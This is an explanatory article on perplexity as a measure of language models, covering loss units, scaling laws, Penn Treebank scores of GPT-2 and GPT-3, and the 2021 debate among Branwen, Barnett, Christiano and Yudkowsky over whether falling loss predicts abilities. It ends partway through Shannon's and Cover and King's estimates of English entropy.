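# Perplexity as a measure of language models, and what it says about their abilities

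## How a language model's loss is measured

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. A language model is a program that reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to each thing that could come next. The more probability it gave to what actually came next, the lower its perplexity. Speech engineers devised the measure in the 1970s, and developers still train systems such as OpenAI's GPT models to reduce its logarithm, the cross-entropy loss. The loss falls smoothly as developers give a model more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), more text and more computing power. Researchers disagree about what they can infer from this fall. In 2021 the writer Gwern Branwen argued that, for models between toy and human level, they can infer nothing from it about what the models can do.

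### From tokens to a loss

Language models predict tokens, which are short pieces of text that may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. *Language Models*, a guide for newcomers by Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), describes how developers usually build the list of tokens. They start with every single character, find the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text, add the joined pair to the list, and repeat until the list has the size they want. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their web text averaged 4.3 characters per token and 1.4 tokens per word.

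Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Each probability is above zero, and together they add up to one. After "The Declaration of Independence was signed by the Second Continental Congress in the year", a model that has learned only English grammar will spread its probability over many years, while a model that has also learned some history will put most of it on 1776. Serrano and colleagues use this example to explain why prediction might be related to ability. They argue that, past a certain point, a model cannot predict text better without absorbing facts and common sense.

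To score the model, take the probability it gave to the token that really came next and ignore the rest. The negative logarithm of that probability is the loss on that token. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.25 costs 1.39, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. The cross-entropy loss of a text of T tokens is the average:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token i | all tokens before i)

The loss is in nats if it is calculated with the natural logarithm and in bits if it is calculated with the logarithm to base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits. For a three-token text with the probabilities just given, the loss is 2.23 nats per token. Most of this comes from one token to which the model gave a very low probability. This is typical, because the loss on a token rises steeply as the probability the model gave it approaches zero.

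In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters in small steps to lower this loss on a very large body of text. They also compute the loss on a validation set, text kept out of training, to find out how well the model predicts text in general. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, held back 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens for testing. If test text leaks into training, a powerful enough model can memorize it, and its perplexity on that text can fall towards 1, the lowest possible value, without any improvement on new text. Most systems that people use have also gone through post-training, in which developers shape the model's behaviour with examples, human preferences or reinforcement learning. The loss discussed here is the pretraining loss, measured before that stage.

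### One value in several units

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

perplexity = e^L

A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options. This does not mean that its best guess is right one time in 20. For example, if one continuation has a probability of 0.9 and another has 0.1, a model that assigns these probabilities has a perplexity of 1.38, but its best guess is right 90% of the time, rather than 72% (1/1.38).

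Two further units divide by the length of the text itself instead of by the number of tokens:

bits per character = total loss in bits / number of characters

bits per byte = total loss in bits / number of bytes

Take a model with a loss of 2.0 nats per token, on English text with 4.5 characters per token:

| Unit | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nats per token | | 2.0 |
| Perplexity per token | e^2.0 | 7.4 |
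| Bits per token | 2.0 / 0.693 | 2.89 |
| Bits per character | 2.89 / 4.5 | 0.64 |
| Bits per byte | 2.89 / 4.5, at one byte per character | 0.64 |
| Perplexity per word | e^(2.0 × 1.4), at 1.4 tokens per word | 16.4 |

In UTF-8, the usual text encoding, nearly every character in plain English text takes one byte, so the loss per character and the loss per byte are almost equal. Most Chinese characters take three bytes, so the loss per byte for Chinese text is about a third of the loss per character.

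The first rows of the table depend on how the developers cut the text into tokens. Suppose a second model gives the same probability to the whole text, but its tokens are twice as long. The same total loss is spread over half as many tokens, so the second model's loss is 4.0 nats per token and its perplexity is e^4.0, or 54.6, the square of the first model's 7.4. The second model looks far worse by perplexity, but both models score 0.64 bits per character. Kaplan and colleagues therefore warn that the constants in their formulas depend on the tokenizer and have no fundamental meaning.

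A model's loss also depends on the test text, whatever unit is used, so a reported loss means little unless the text is named. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested DeepMind's model Chinchilla on 19 parts of The Pile, a public collection of text in many genres. Chinchilla's loss was 0.337 bits per byte on computer code from GitHub and 1.111 on a set of mathematics problems.

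### Where the measure came from

Frederick Jelinek and colleagues at IBM introduced perplexity in 1977 to describe how hard a speech recognition task is. Vocabulary size is a poor guide to difficulty, because a task with a thousand-word vocabulary is easy if the grammar allows only five words at each point. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would be just as hard to choose between. Engineers later used it to compare models on the same text.

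Loss was more useful for comparing language models than the error rate, the share of next words that a model gets wrong. Serrano and colleagues point out that early models missed nearly every word, so their error rates were all close to one and did little to distinguish them. Loss improves when the probability of the right word rises from 0.01 to 0.05, even if that word is still not the model's first guess. Measuring it doesn't require anyone to label data or judge outputs, because any text already contains the right answers. Loss also changes smoothly with each parameter, so developers can use calculus to find the small adjustments that lower it, and can use the same measure to train and evaluate a model.

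### The part that training can reduce

No model can bring its loss to zero, because people do not write predictably enough. Write p for the true probabilities of the next token and q for the model's. The expected loss then splits exactly in two:

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence), which is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones and positive otherwise. As *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) notes, the entropy depends only on what the model has to predict. Training can therefore reduce only the divergence.

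Suppose writers follow a certain phrase with "tea" 90% of the time and "coffee" 10% of the time. A model that predicts exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.47 bits, the lowest possible. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit, of which 0.53 is divergence. Giving "tea" 0.8 and "coffee" 0.2 reduces the loss to 0.52 bits. Giving them 0.99 and 0.01 raises it to 0.68, because the model correctly ranks "tea" first but gives it too high a probability.

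The floor also depends on how much of the preceding text the model can use. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, define a separate floor for each context length. The floor falls as the context grows because earlier sentences help predict later ones. Nobody knows the true distribution p for real text, so experimenters measure the total loss and estimate the entropy by other means, for instance from the level that losses approach as models get larger. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) uses this method, treating the fitted constant as an estimate of the entropy and the remainder as an approximation to the divergence.

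### How loss falls with scale

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers (the type of neural network behind almost all current language models) with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss followed a power law in parameters, in data and in computing power. Each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95 when there was enough data and computing power. A power law approaches zero, but they acknowledged that the loss had to level off above zero because language has entropy.

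Hoffmann and colleagues put the floor into the formula. From more than 400 training runs they fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor and should correspond to the entropy of the text. A/N^a is the penalty for finite size: even a perfectly trained network of N parameters falls short of the ideal. B/D^b is the penalty for finite training, since the network takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample. The constants A and B set how large the penalties are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, call this arguably the most popular form of scaling law.

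The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, working at the research organization Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the runs from a published plot and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data penalty by some 13% at a typical dataset size. Their own fit, in nats per token, is

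L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.817 (the floor) + 0.082 (from limited parameters) + 0.075 (from limited data), or 1.97. DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens and roughly the same computing budget, comes to 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132, or 2.00. Gopher's fourfold advantage in size does not make up for its shortage of data. On this fit, the floor accounts for more than nine tenths of Chinchilla's loss, and unlimited parameters and data would only reduce its perplexity from 7.2 to 6.2. The original constants, unrounded, give Chinchilla a similar total of 1.92 but put 0.23 nats of it above the floor, compared with 0.16 in the refit. Training runs of this kind determine the total loss much more precisely than how it divides among the three terms.

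The comparison of the two models settled a dispute over how to divide computing power between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using a tenfold increase in computing power to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the data, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Later work, recounted in *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), traced the disagreement to choices of method that affect small models most, such as which parameters to count. In the newer account, a and b are nearly equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this makes the best ratio of tokens to parameters almost constant across computing budgets. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that ratio at around 20.

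Researchers agree less about how far ahead the formula is reliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that its predictions get worse as the gap widens between the runs used for fitting and the run to be predicted. One reason, according to Mlodozeniec and Frei, is that different constants can fit the same data equally well. For four published sets of runs, they looked for constants that fit at least as well as those from the standard procedure, then extended the curves to 300 times the largest computing budget in each set. The curves differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the computing power needed to reach the same loss. Careless experiments also make forecasts less reliable. Lourie and colleagues found no scaling law in models of 4 to 34 million parameters when they tried only 4 training configurations at each scale, but got an accurate one with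 256. These results don't cast doubt on the smooth fall in loss, but they do mean that long-range forecasts of it need a wide margin of error.

For a long time, researchers knew only from observation that the loss falls as a power law. Cagnetta and colleagues offer an explanation for the case where data is the limiting factor. Words far apart in a text are only weakly related, so a model needs many examples to distinguish the relation from chance. With more data, it can use tokens further back, which slightly reduces its uncertainty about the next token. Cagnetta and colleagues studied two collections of text, children's stories written by GPT models and Wikipedia articles. They measured how fast this uncertainty falls as the context gets longer and how fast correlations between tokens weaken with distance. From those two rates, they predicted the exponent of the loss curve without adjusting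 any constants. The losses of small transformers they trained on the same texts closely matched the prediction.

### Loss and downstream tasks

Most people want a language model for downstream tasks, which are uses or tests other than predicting text, such as answering questions or writing code. A small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in scores on these tasks. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 parts of The Pile, but mostly by about 0.03 bits per byte. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.5% correctly, more than seven points above Gopher. The gain varied by subject. Chinchilla scored 56.5% on professional law, compared with Gopher's 44.5%, but its score on college mathematics was lower, at 32% compared with 37%.

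In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements" and left open whether lower loss would improve performance on tasks that matter. The question is hardest to answer for models of intermediate scale, which do more than produce fluent text but don't yet match people at most tasks. Branwen's argument concerns these models. At the bottom of this range, grammar visibly improves as loss falls, and at the top a model would predict text as well as its human readers do.

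## The argument over Penn Treebank scores and GPT-3

Branwen made his argument during a dispute about a benchmark score. In May 2020 OpenAI reported in a paper that GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, had achieved a record low perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal text. Matthew Barnett, who forecasts progress in AI, thought the record put GPT-3 only a little ahead of the existing trend. Branwen replied that the trend had nothing to do with why GPT-3 was important.

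### The test and its record before GPT-2

The Penn Treebank has about a million words, which is very small by current standards. *Dependency-based Mixture Language Models* (2022) gives the usual division: 42,068 sentences for training, 3,370 for validation and 3,761 for testing. The vocabulary is limited to 10,000 words, and a placeholder replaces any rarer word. On the standard test, a model therefore chooses among 10,000 options at each step, and its score is its perplexity per word.

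Penn Treebank also has a character-level version, in which the model predicts the text one character at a time and is scored in bits per character. *Improved Language Modeling by Decoding the Past* (2018) treats the word-level and character-level versions as separate benchmarks, and scores on one don't carry over to the other.

The earliest Penn Treebank scores come from n-gram models, which count how often each word followed the previous few words in the training text. They can't use anything further back, and their perplexities were typically above 100. Neural networks did much better, especially long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read one word at a time and carry a running memory forward. Merity, Keskar and Socher reported the best-known result, 57.3, in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017). To keep the network from memorizing such a small training text,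 they randomly cut connections between its memory at one word and its memory at the next during training. They also averaged the parameters over the later part of training. Adding a cache, which raises the probability of words that have appeared recently, improved their score to 52.8.

After that, researchers competed over small margins. *Modeling Local Dependence in Natural Language with Multi-channel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) reported a perplexity of 52.6, which was 0.2 lower than what its authors considered the previous best. *Improving Neural Language Models by Segmenting, Attending, and Predicting the Future* (2019) improved on Merity and colleagues' 57.3 by 1.6 points by training the network to predict phrases.

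### The scores of GPT-2 and GPT-3

Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). They trained it on web pages and then tested it on the Penn Treebank without training it on the Treebank's own sentences, which is called zero-shot testing. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 35.76, according to the paper's results as reproduced in AlphaNeural's *gpt2 xl*.

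GPT-3 scored 20.50, also zero-shot. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, describes this as a new record by 15 points. The paper explains that it reports perplexity on this one corpus because GPT-3's training data included all the text of four Wikipedia-based tests and much of another benchmark, the One Billion Word corpus, so scores on those would have partly measured memory. The Penn Treebank largely escaped this problem because it is older than the modern internet.

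| Model | Year | Trained on the Treebank? | Perplexity per word | Bits per character (converted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM of Merity and colleagues | 2017 | Yes | 57.3 | 1.04 |
| The same with a cache | 2017 | Yes | 52.8 | 1.02 |
| Multi-channel LSTM | 2018 | Yes | 52.6 | 1.02 |
| LSTM with phrase prediction | 2019 | Yes | 55.7 | 1.04 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | No | 35.76 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | No | 20.50 | 0.78 |

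The table mixes two kinds of achievement. The LSTM scores show how much a network can learn from a million words, while the GPT scores show how well a network trained on a large part of the web predicts newspaper text that wasn't in its training data. A line through all the scores records the best available score but doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

### Converting the scores to bits per character

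Branwen stated his argument in bits per character, so comparing his figures with the published ones takes a conversion:

bits per character = log₂(perplexity per word) / characters per word

Words in the Penn Treebank average about 5.6 characters, including the space. GPT-2's perplexity of 35.76 corresponds to log₂(35.76) = 5.16 bits per word, or 0.92 bits per character. GPT-3's perplexity of 20.50 corresponds to log₂(20.50) = 4.36 bits per word, or 0.78 bits per character.

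Branwen called a model at 0.95 "a laughable toy" and one at 0.90 "largely useless", and said that a model at 0.80 was useful. These figures convert back to perplexities of about 40, 33 and 22. GPT-2's perplexity falls between the first two, and GPT-3's is slightly better than the third. Branwen did not explain how he got his figures, but they fit the two models well enough that he was probably describing them.

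The second decimal place of the converted scores means little, because it depends on the assumed word length. If the average word has 5.4 characters, GPT-2 scores 0.96 bits per character and GPT-3 scores 0.81. At 5.8 characters, they score 0.89 and 0.75. These shifts are nearly as large as the gap between Branwen's toy and his largely useless model. The scores also depend on how the text is prepared. The placeholder for unknown words almost never occurs on the web, so Radford and colleagues ran the test text through programs that undid as much of the Treebank's artificial formatting as they could. This lowered GPT-2's perplexities by 2.5 to 5 points, or up to about 0.03 bits per character on the Treebank. The converted scores come from the word version of the test, so they are not comparable with results on the character version. They are, however, roughly similar to GPT-2's directly measured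 scores on two collections of Wikipedia text, 0.93 bits per byte and 0.98 bits per character.

The gap between the two models is large enough to remain despite these caveats, and it looks smaller than it is when measured in bits per character. A difference of 0.14 bits per character amounts to 0.80 bits per word, so GPT-3 gave the correct word, on a geometric average, 1.74 times the probability that GPT-2 gave it. Over a paragraph of a hundred words, GPT-3's probability would be about 2⁸⁰ times GPT-2's. Part of the surprise in Branwen's comparison therefore comes from the choice of unit, but his question about what a model can do at each value remains whichever unit one uses.

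### How the dispute began

In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, debated how suddenly advanced AI would change the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the disagreement back to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, who expected a revolution as gradual as the agricultural and industrial ones. Christiano had defined the gradual view precisely as the prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected every very powerful system to have a slightly weaker predecessor with almost as much impact. Yudkowsky thought the predecessors would exist but might have negligible impact, because small technical improvements can carry a system over a threshold.

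The transcript appeared in November 2021, and the discussion continued in the comments. Christiano wrote that GPT-3 had been much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's. Barnett supported him with a chart of Penn Treebank scores over time. The last drop on the chart came from GPT-3, and Barnett estimated that ordinary progress would have reached the same score in another one or two years. He called this a discontinuity, but not a very shocking one. He also suggested that GPT-3 had seemed so impressive because OpenAI was good at marketing, though he later withdrew the word "marketing".

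Barnett's estimate depends on whether GPT-2 counts as part of the trend. Between August 2017 and November 2018, the LSTM scores in the table improved by 0.12 bits per word. At that pace, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would have taken about eight years. At the pace from the 2017 LSTM to GPT-2, it would have taken a little under two years. It actually took 15 months. Barnett had more data than these few scores, but any chart of this kind has the same problem, because GPT-2 was itself a departure from earlier models and including it makes GPT-3 look ordinary.

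Branwen didn't dispute the chart but objected that it measured the wrong thing. He pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-3 with hardly any publicity, and that many of the paper's first readers found it disappointing. He had described the same reception in his earlier essay on the *scaling hypothesis*, where he listed what impressed him instead. Given a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 could do arithmetic, translate, unscramble anagrams and solve analogies from the SAT, an American college admissions test, though OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

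### Branwen's argument

Branwen's comment is a polemic, and much of it is an imaginary interview with a forecaster who can only extend lines on a graph. The argument underneath has four premises:

- Loss falls smoothly as developers scale up their models.
- The abilities that people care about do not improve smoothly.
- Nobody knows a rule that links a given loss to a given ability.
- Only one value of the loss has a known meaning in advance, the one at which a model has reached human level.

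He concluded that, for models below human level, predicting perplexity does not help predict what the models will be able to do.

Nobody in the discussion denied that loss falls smoothly as models grow. Kaplan and colleagues had already shown this for OpenAI's smaller models, and *The Pile* (2021) extended the evidence to GPT-3 by testing every version of GPT-2 and the four versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold access to. Larger models generally had lower perplexity, and the GPT-3 models followed a fitted scaling law. The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had not published the sizes of the models it was selling, so the sizes used in the fit were assumptions.

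Branwen based his claim that abilities improve unevenly on the tasks GPT-3 could suddenly do and on scores from downstream tasks, which he described as wildly jumpy. He also guessed at how jumpy abilities could produce a smooth loss. Each ability might follow an S-shaped curve, flat at first, then steep, then flat again, and lower the loss a little when the model acquired it. Hundreds or thousands of these curves, rising at different times, would add up to what looks like a smooth decline. If so, a forecaster might see nothing unusual in the loss when a particular ability appears. Branwen presented this as a belief and cited no measurements for it.

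The argument depends mainly on the claim that nobody knows a rule linking loss to abilities. Without such a rule, the loss would be a poor guide even to abilities that improved steadily, but a forecaster who had one could predict even abilities that arrived in jumps. A commenter named Vaniver illustrated this with Elo ratings, which measure a player's strength from wins and losses. Suppose the ratings of Go programs rise in a straight line and we know the rating of human professionals. We can then use the line to predict when programs will suddenly start to beat professionals. A Penn Treebank chart has no line marking the score at which a model is good enough to sell, and Vaniver thought this was why the chart would not have predicted that GPT-3 could become a commercial product when GPT-2 could not. Barnett answered that every product's revenue jumps when it goes from nothing to something,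 and that revenue afterwards would probably grow continuously. That may be so, but it doesn't explain how anyone could have used the chart to predict when the revenue would start.

Branwen claimed more than his premises support. He said that perplexity gives no information about intermediate levels, yet he accepted that lower loss had accompanied better models. His imaginary forecaster even gives this as the reason for using the measure. The premises support a narrower conclusion, that loss can rank models but doesn't show what a model of a given rank can do.

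### Barnett's reply and the Meena chatbot

Barnett disputed the claim that no rule links loss to ability. He said researchers have many measures of particular tasks and routinely study how these depend on perplexity. He granted that some abilities, possibly arithmetic, might appear abruptly while perplexity changed smoothly, but he expected such cases to be much rarer than the opposite. He cited Google's chatbot Meena as an example of a close relationship between perplexity and ability.

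Meena had 2.6 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to score conversation. People judge whether each reply makes sense in context and, if it does, whether it is specific. "That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would fit dozens of other remarks. The Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) is the mean of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

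The second question prevents a chatbot from scoring well with dull replies. To demonstrate this, the team built a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for the chatbot DialoGPT. But they found none of them specific, so the program's SSA was 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

The team then scored different versions of Meena in two ways. In the first, each version replied to the same 1,477 conversation openings, and five paid workers judged every reply. In the second, people held 100 conversations with each version, on any topic and for at least 14 turns, and labelled its replies as they went. Versions with lower perplexity scored higher in both tests. In the free conversations, differences in perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA (R² = 0.93 for a straight-line fit).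 The best version had a perplexity of 10.2 per token and an SSA of 72%. People talking to each other scored 86%, and the team suggested that a chatbot might reach this level if its developers could lower its perplexity enough.

Meena is a counterexample to the claim that one can infer nothing about intermediate models from their loss. All its versions were below human level, and one could have estimated a new version's SSA from its perplexity. The relationship surprised the researchers because earlier studies had found that automatic scores such as BLEU, which counts overlapping words, agreed poorly with human judgement.

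It is also about as favourable a case as one could choose for linking perplexity to ability. The versions belonged to one family of models, and the team measured their perplexity on conversations, which is also what people judged them on. Learning to predict what people say next is close to learning to give sensible, specific replies. A linear relationship in conversation doesn't show that one exists for writing software or breaking into computers, the kinds of ability Branwen asked about. The human labels were also rather noisy. Workers agreed on sensibleness 76% of the time and on specificity 66% of the time, although averaging over many replies reduces the noise.

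Another result from the same project limits even this rule. When the team tuned how Meena chose its words and added a filter for its replies, its SSA rose from 72% to 79%. The gain came from changing which replies the chatbot gave and did not rely on better prediction of the test text. Adiwardana and colleagues could therefore predict conversation quality from perplexity only if the rest of the system stayed the same.

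### Were the jumps real?

Barnett also questioned whether abilities had jumped at all. He found it a bit suspicious that perplexity, which had improved smoothly, was easy to measure, while the abilities that had supposedly jumped were not. People had told him that GPT-3 was a departure from earlier progress, but they had not shown him what earlier progress on the same abilities looked like. He also argued that if Christiano's advice was to extrapolate trends, a trend that continued was evidence for Christiano's view.

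Edouard Harris, another commenter, replied that some of the jumps were easy to measure, and gave arithmetic as an example. He thought that an ability could improve continuously with scale and still surprise people, because developers scale up in large steps. If an ability improves steeply over a narrow range of sizes, one model may have almost none of it and the next may already have made half of the improvement. Barnett could then be right that a fine enough series of models would show gradual improvement, even if Branwen was also right that nobody predicted it from the models that developers actually built.

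Harris also argued that nobody seemed to have predicted a model's abilities from its size, despite good commercial reasons to do so, which suggested that it was too hard. Barnett had pointed out that a failure to predict counts against a theory only if its supporters tried. Harris acknowledged that he knew of no such attempts, so his inference is plausible but untested. He noted that OpenAI might be an exception, since it had bet heavily, and correctly, that a larger model would be more capable overall.

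Much of the argument was about what would count as having predicted GPT-3. Barnett said that competent observers in 2018 could have extrapolated the charts and expected a model with roughly GPT-3's scores. Branwen asked him to name anyone who had said in 2018 that models would learn from examples in the prompt once they reached a certain size. Barnett knew of no one, and said this was a different and far more specific question. A commenter then restated Branwen's thesis as the claim that smooth progress on a benchmark had led to surprising changes in ability. Barnett called this reasonable and apologized for having missed it, if that was what Branwen meant.

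### Task scores and bets

Christiano thought Branwen was attacking a position few people held. He said that people who work on large models usually extrapolate scores on the tasks they care about, not perplexity. He accepted that people were surprised by how capable GPT-3 seemed, but he thought the interesting claim in the GPT-3 paper was that trends would continue where pessimists had expected them to break. In his view, the graphs for individual tasks supported this claim as well as the perplexity graph did.

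This reply avoids the need for the missing rule by leaving loss out of the forecast. If past scores on a coding test predict future scores, the forecaster doesn't need to know what any perplexity means. But the method requires an existing test on which models already score above zero, so it can't forecast abilities that no one has thought to measure or that all current models lack. Several items on Branwen's list were of this kind.

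Christiano also wanted forecasts from the other side. He told Yudkowsky that he was happy to predict benchmark scores or the money people would pay for AI systems, and that Yudkowsky should propose better quantities if he thought these were the wrong ones. Barnett similarly asked for a bet that something measurable, such as SSA, would jump.

The two debaters did find one subject on which their forecasts differed, the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI system would be capable of a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano first gave less than 4%, then 8%. He planned to forecast such results by drawing roughly straight lines through scores on theorem-proving tests, though he warned that the field was too young to extrapolate far. In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores. The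 outcome favours Yudkowsky's estimate over Christiano's later estimate by a factor of two, which is modest evidence from a single event, but it shows that extrapolating task scores can also miss a large advance within four years.

### The comparison with transistors

One commenter defended perplexity against Branwen's claim that researchers chose bits per character after the fact, out of thousands of possible metrics, because it happened to work. The commenter called the measure a continuous version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. A model that predicts human text perfectly can also imitate it, and a weaker model gets partial credit. On this view, researchers had a reason to care about the measure long before GPT-3, but early models were so poor that nobody thought to ask how close they were to passing. One early model had written that the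 meaning of life is "only if an end would be of the whole supplier".

The commenter then compared the falling loss with Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. No one could have used that trend to predict the transistor density at which the iPhone would appear, or when microcontrollers would become cheap enough to replace simple switches. But someone who trusted the trend would have correctly expected computing to change a great deal. In the same way, a steady fall in bits per character indicates that more surprising abilities are coming, though it doesn't identify them.

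On this view, most of Branwen's claims are right, but they don't make perplexity useless. Branwen, too, thought GPT-3 mattered because it showed that scaling still worked. Tamay Besiroglu, who later led the re-analysis of the Chinchilla formula, asked him why straight lines were acceptable when progress was plotted against computing power but meaningless when it was plotted against time. The two positions can be reconciled if a continuing trend lets us predict that larger models will keep improving, but not how.

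The comparison has a weakness, which the commenter partly acknowledged. Foreseeing the importance of transistors required understanding how they relate to computation, and engineers did understand this. Twice as many transistors allow more memory and more operations per second, and programmers knew how to use both. The dispute was about the corresponding relation between loss and useful abilities. Without knowing that relation, a forecaster can expect large effects but has little idea how large they will be or how soon they will come.

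### Why Yudkowsky agreed with Branwen

Yudkowsky said that Branwen's questions were part of the reason he had trouble betting with Christiano. He had no confident answers to them and regarded each as a possible break from trend. He cared about a smooth graph of perplexity against computing power only if it helped answer such questions, and he thought there was no known way to use it for that. He objected to what he saw as a shell game, in which abilities visible to users change abruptly, someone points to an underlying quantity that changed smoothly, and the audience is led to expect gradual changes in the visible abilities too.

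He compared this with trying to predict the Moon landing from the growth of the human brain over the past million years. Brain size may have followed a smooth trend, but nobody could have used it to predict the date of the landing. For AI, he thought the smooth curves might contain enough information in principle. Someone who had watched AI develop on other planets could know where on the curve the important abilities appear. We have no other planets to observe, so we can only identify those points after we have passed them.

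Christiano rejected this as "totally bogus". He suspected that Yudkowsky had no method for predicting benchmarks, revenue or anything else measurable. The complaint has some force, since a theory that allows both smooth progress and sudden jumps is hard to refute. But it is aimed at Yudkowsky's wider views about the future, and Branwen's point that a model's loss, or perplexity, doesn't settle what it will do is independent of those views.

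The exchange barely addressed Branwen's remaining premise, that perplexity has a known meaning at human level. He thought this one known point was of no practical use, because a measure that becomes informative only once a model has reached human level gives no warning. He compared it to learning that a chamber of a revolver was empty by pulling the trigger. The commenter who invoked the Turing test had a similar end point in mind, but neither said at what perplexity a model would reach it. Finding that value would require knowing how well people predict text.

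## The lowest possible loss and the comparison with human readers

Branwen claimed that perplexity reveals nothing about a model's ability, except that it has a known meaning once the model reaches human level. Testing that exception requires two numbers, the loss of a perfect predictor (the entropy floor) and the loss of a human reader. Writers have often used one in place of the other. No reader can do better than the floor on average, and the evidence suggests that people do much worse.

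### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, first estimated the entropy of English by counting letters. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits. Accounting for letter frequencies reduces this to 4.14 bits, and knowing the previous two letters reduces it to about 3.3. Nobody had tables for longer sequences, so in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) Shannon relied on people's extensive implicit knowledge of the statistics of their language.

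In Shannon's game, a player sees the start of a passage and guesses the next character, which is one of 26 letters or a space. The player keeps guessing until correct, and the experimenter records the number of guesses. In one passage of 102 characters, the player guessed 79 correctly on the first try and needed more than five guesses for only eight.

The list of guess counts contains as much information as the passage. Imagine that the player has an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order. Given only the list, the twin could recover the passage by writing down their own first guess wherever the list has a 1, their fifth guess wherever it has a 5, and so on. Shannon could therefore study the list, which is much simpler because it consists mostly of ones. If q₁ is the share of characters that took one guess, q₂ the share that took two, and so on, then for an ideal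 player the entropy lies between

lower bound = Σ i × (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) × log₂ i

upper bound = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

When the player knew the preceding 100 letters of a biography of Thomas Jefferson, they guessed the next letter correctly on the first try 80% of the time, and the bounds on the entropy were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

The bounds differ because a guess count doesn't show how sure the player should have been. Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second guess the other 20%. If every character is an 80–20 choice, the entropy is 0.72 bits per character. If 60% of the characters are certain and the rest are coin flips between two letters, it is 0.4 bits. Both kinds of text produce the same counts, and the formulas give these two values as the upper and lower bounds.

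The upper bound holds no matter how badly people guess. Shannon proved the lower bound only for a player who always guesses in the best possible order, though he argued from rough calculations that it was low enough to allow for human mistakes. His samples were also so small that his upper bound rises from 2.2 bits with five letters known to 2.8 with six, although extra context can't make a text harder to predict. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney later simulated the game with models whose entropy he knew, and concluded that Shannon's data pointed to 1.1 bits or less.

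### From guesses to bets

Shannon's results don't give a human loss that we can compare directly with a model's. As *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out, players in the guessing game try to give the right answer, while language modelling requires probabilities. A player who is 99% sure of a letter and one who is 40% sure may make the same guess, but their losses would be very different.

Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, solved this by having people bet. The player starts with a capital of 1, divides all of it among the 27 characters, and gets back 27 times the stake on the correct one. If the capital after n characters is Sₙ, the estimate is

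H = (1 − (1/n) log₂₇ Sₙ) × log₂ 27

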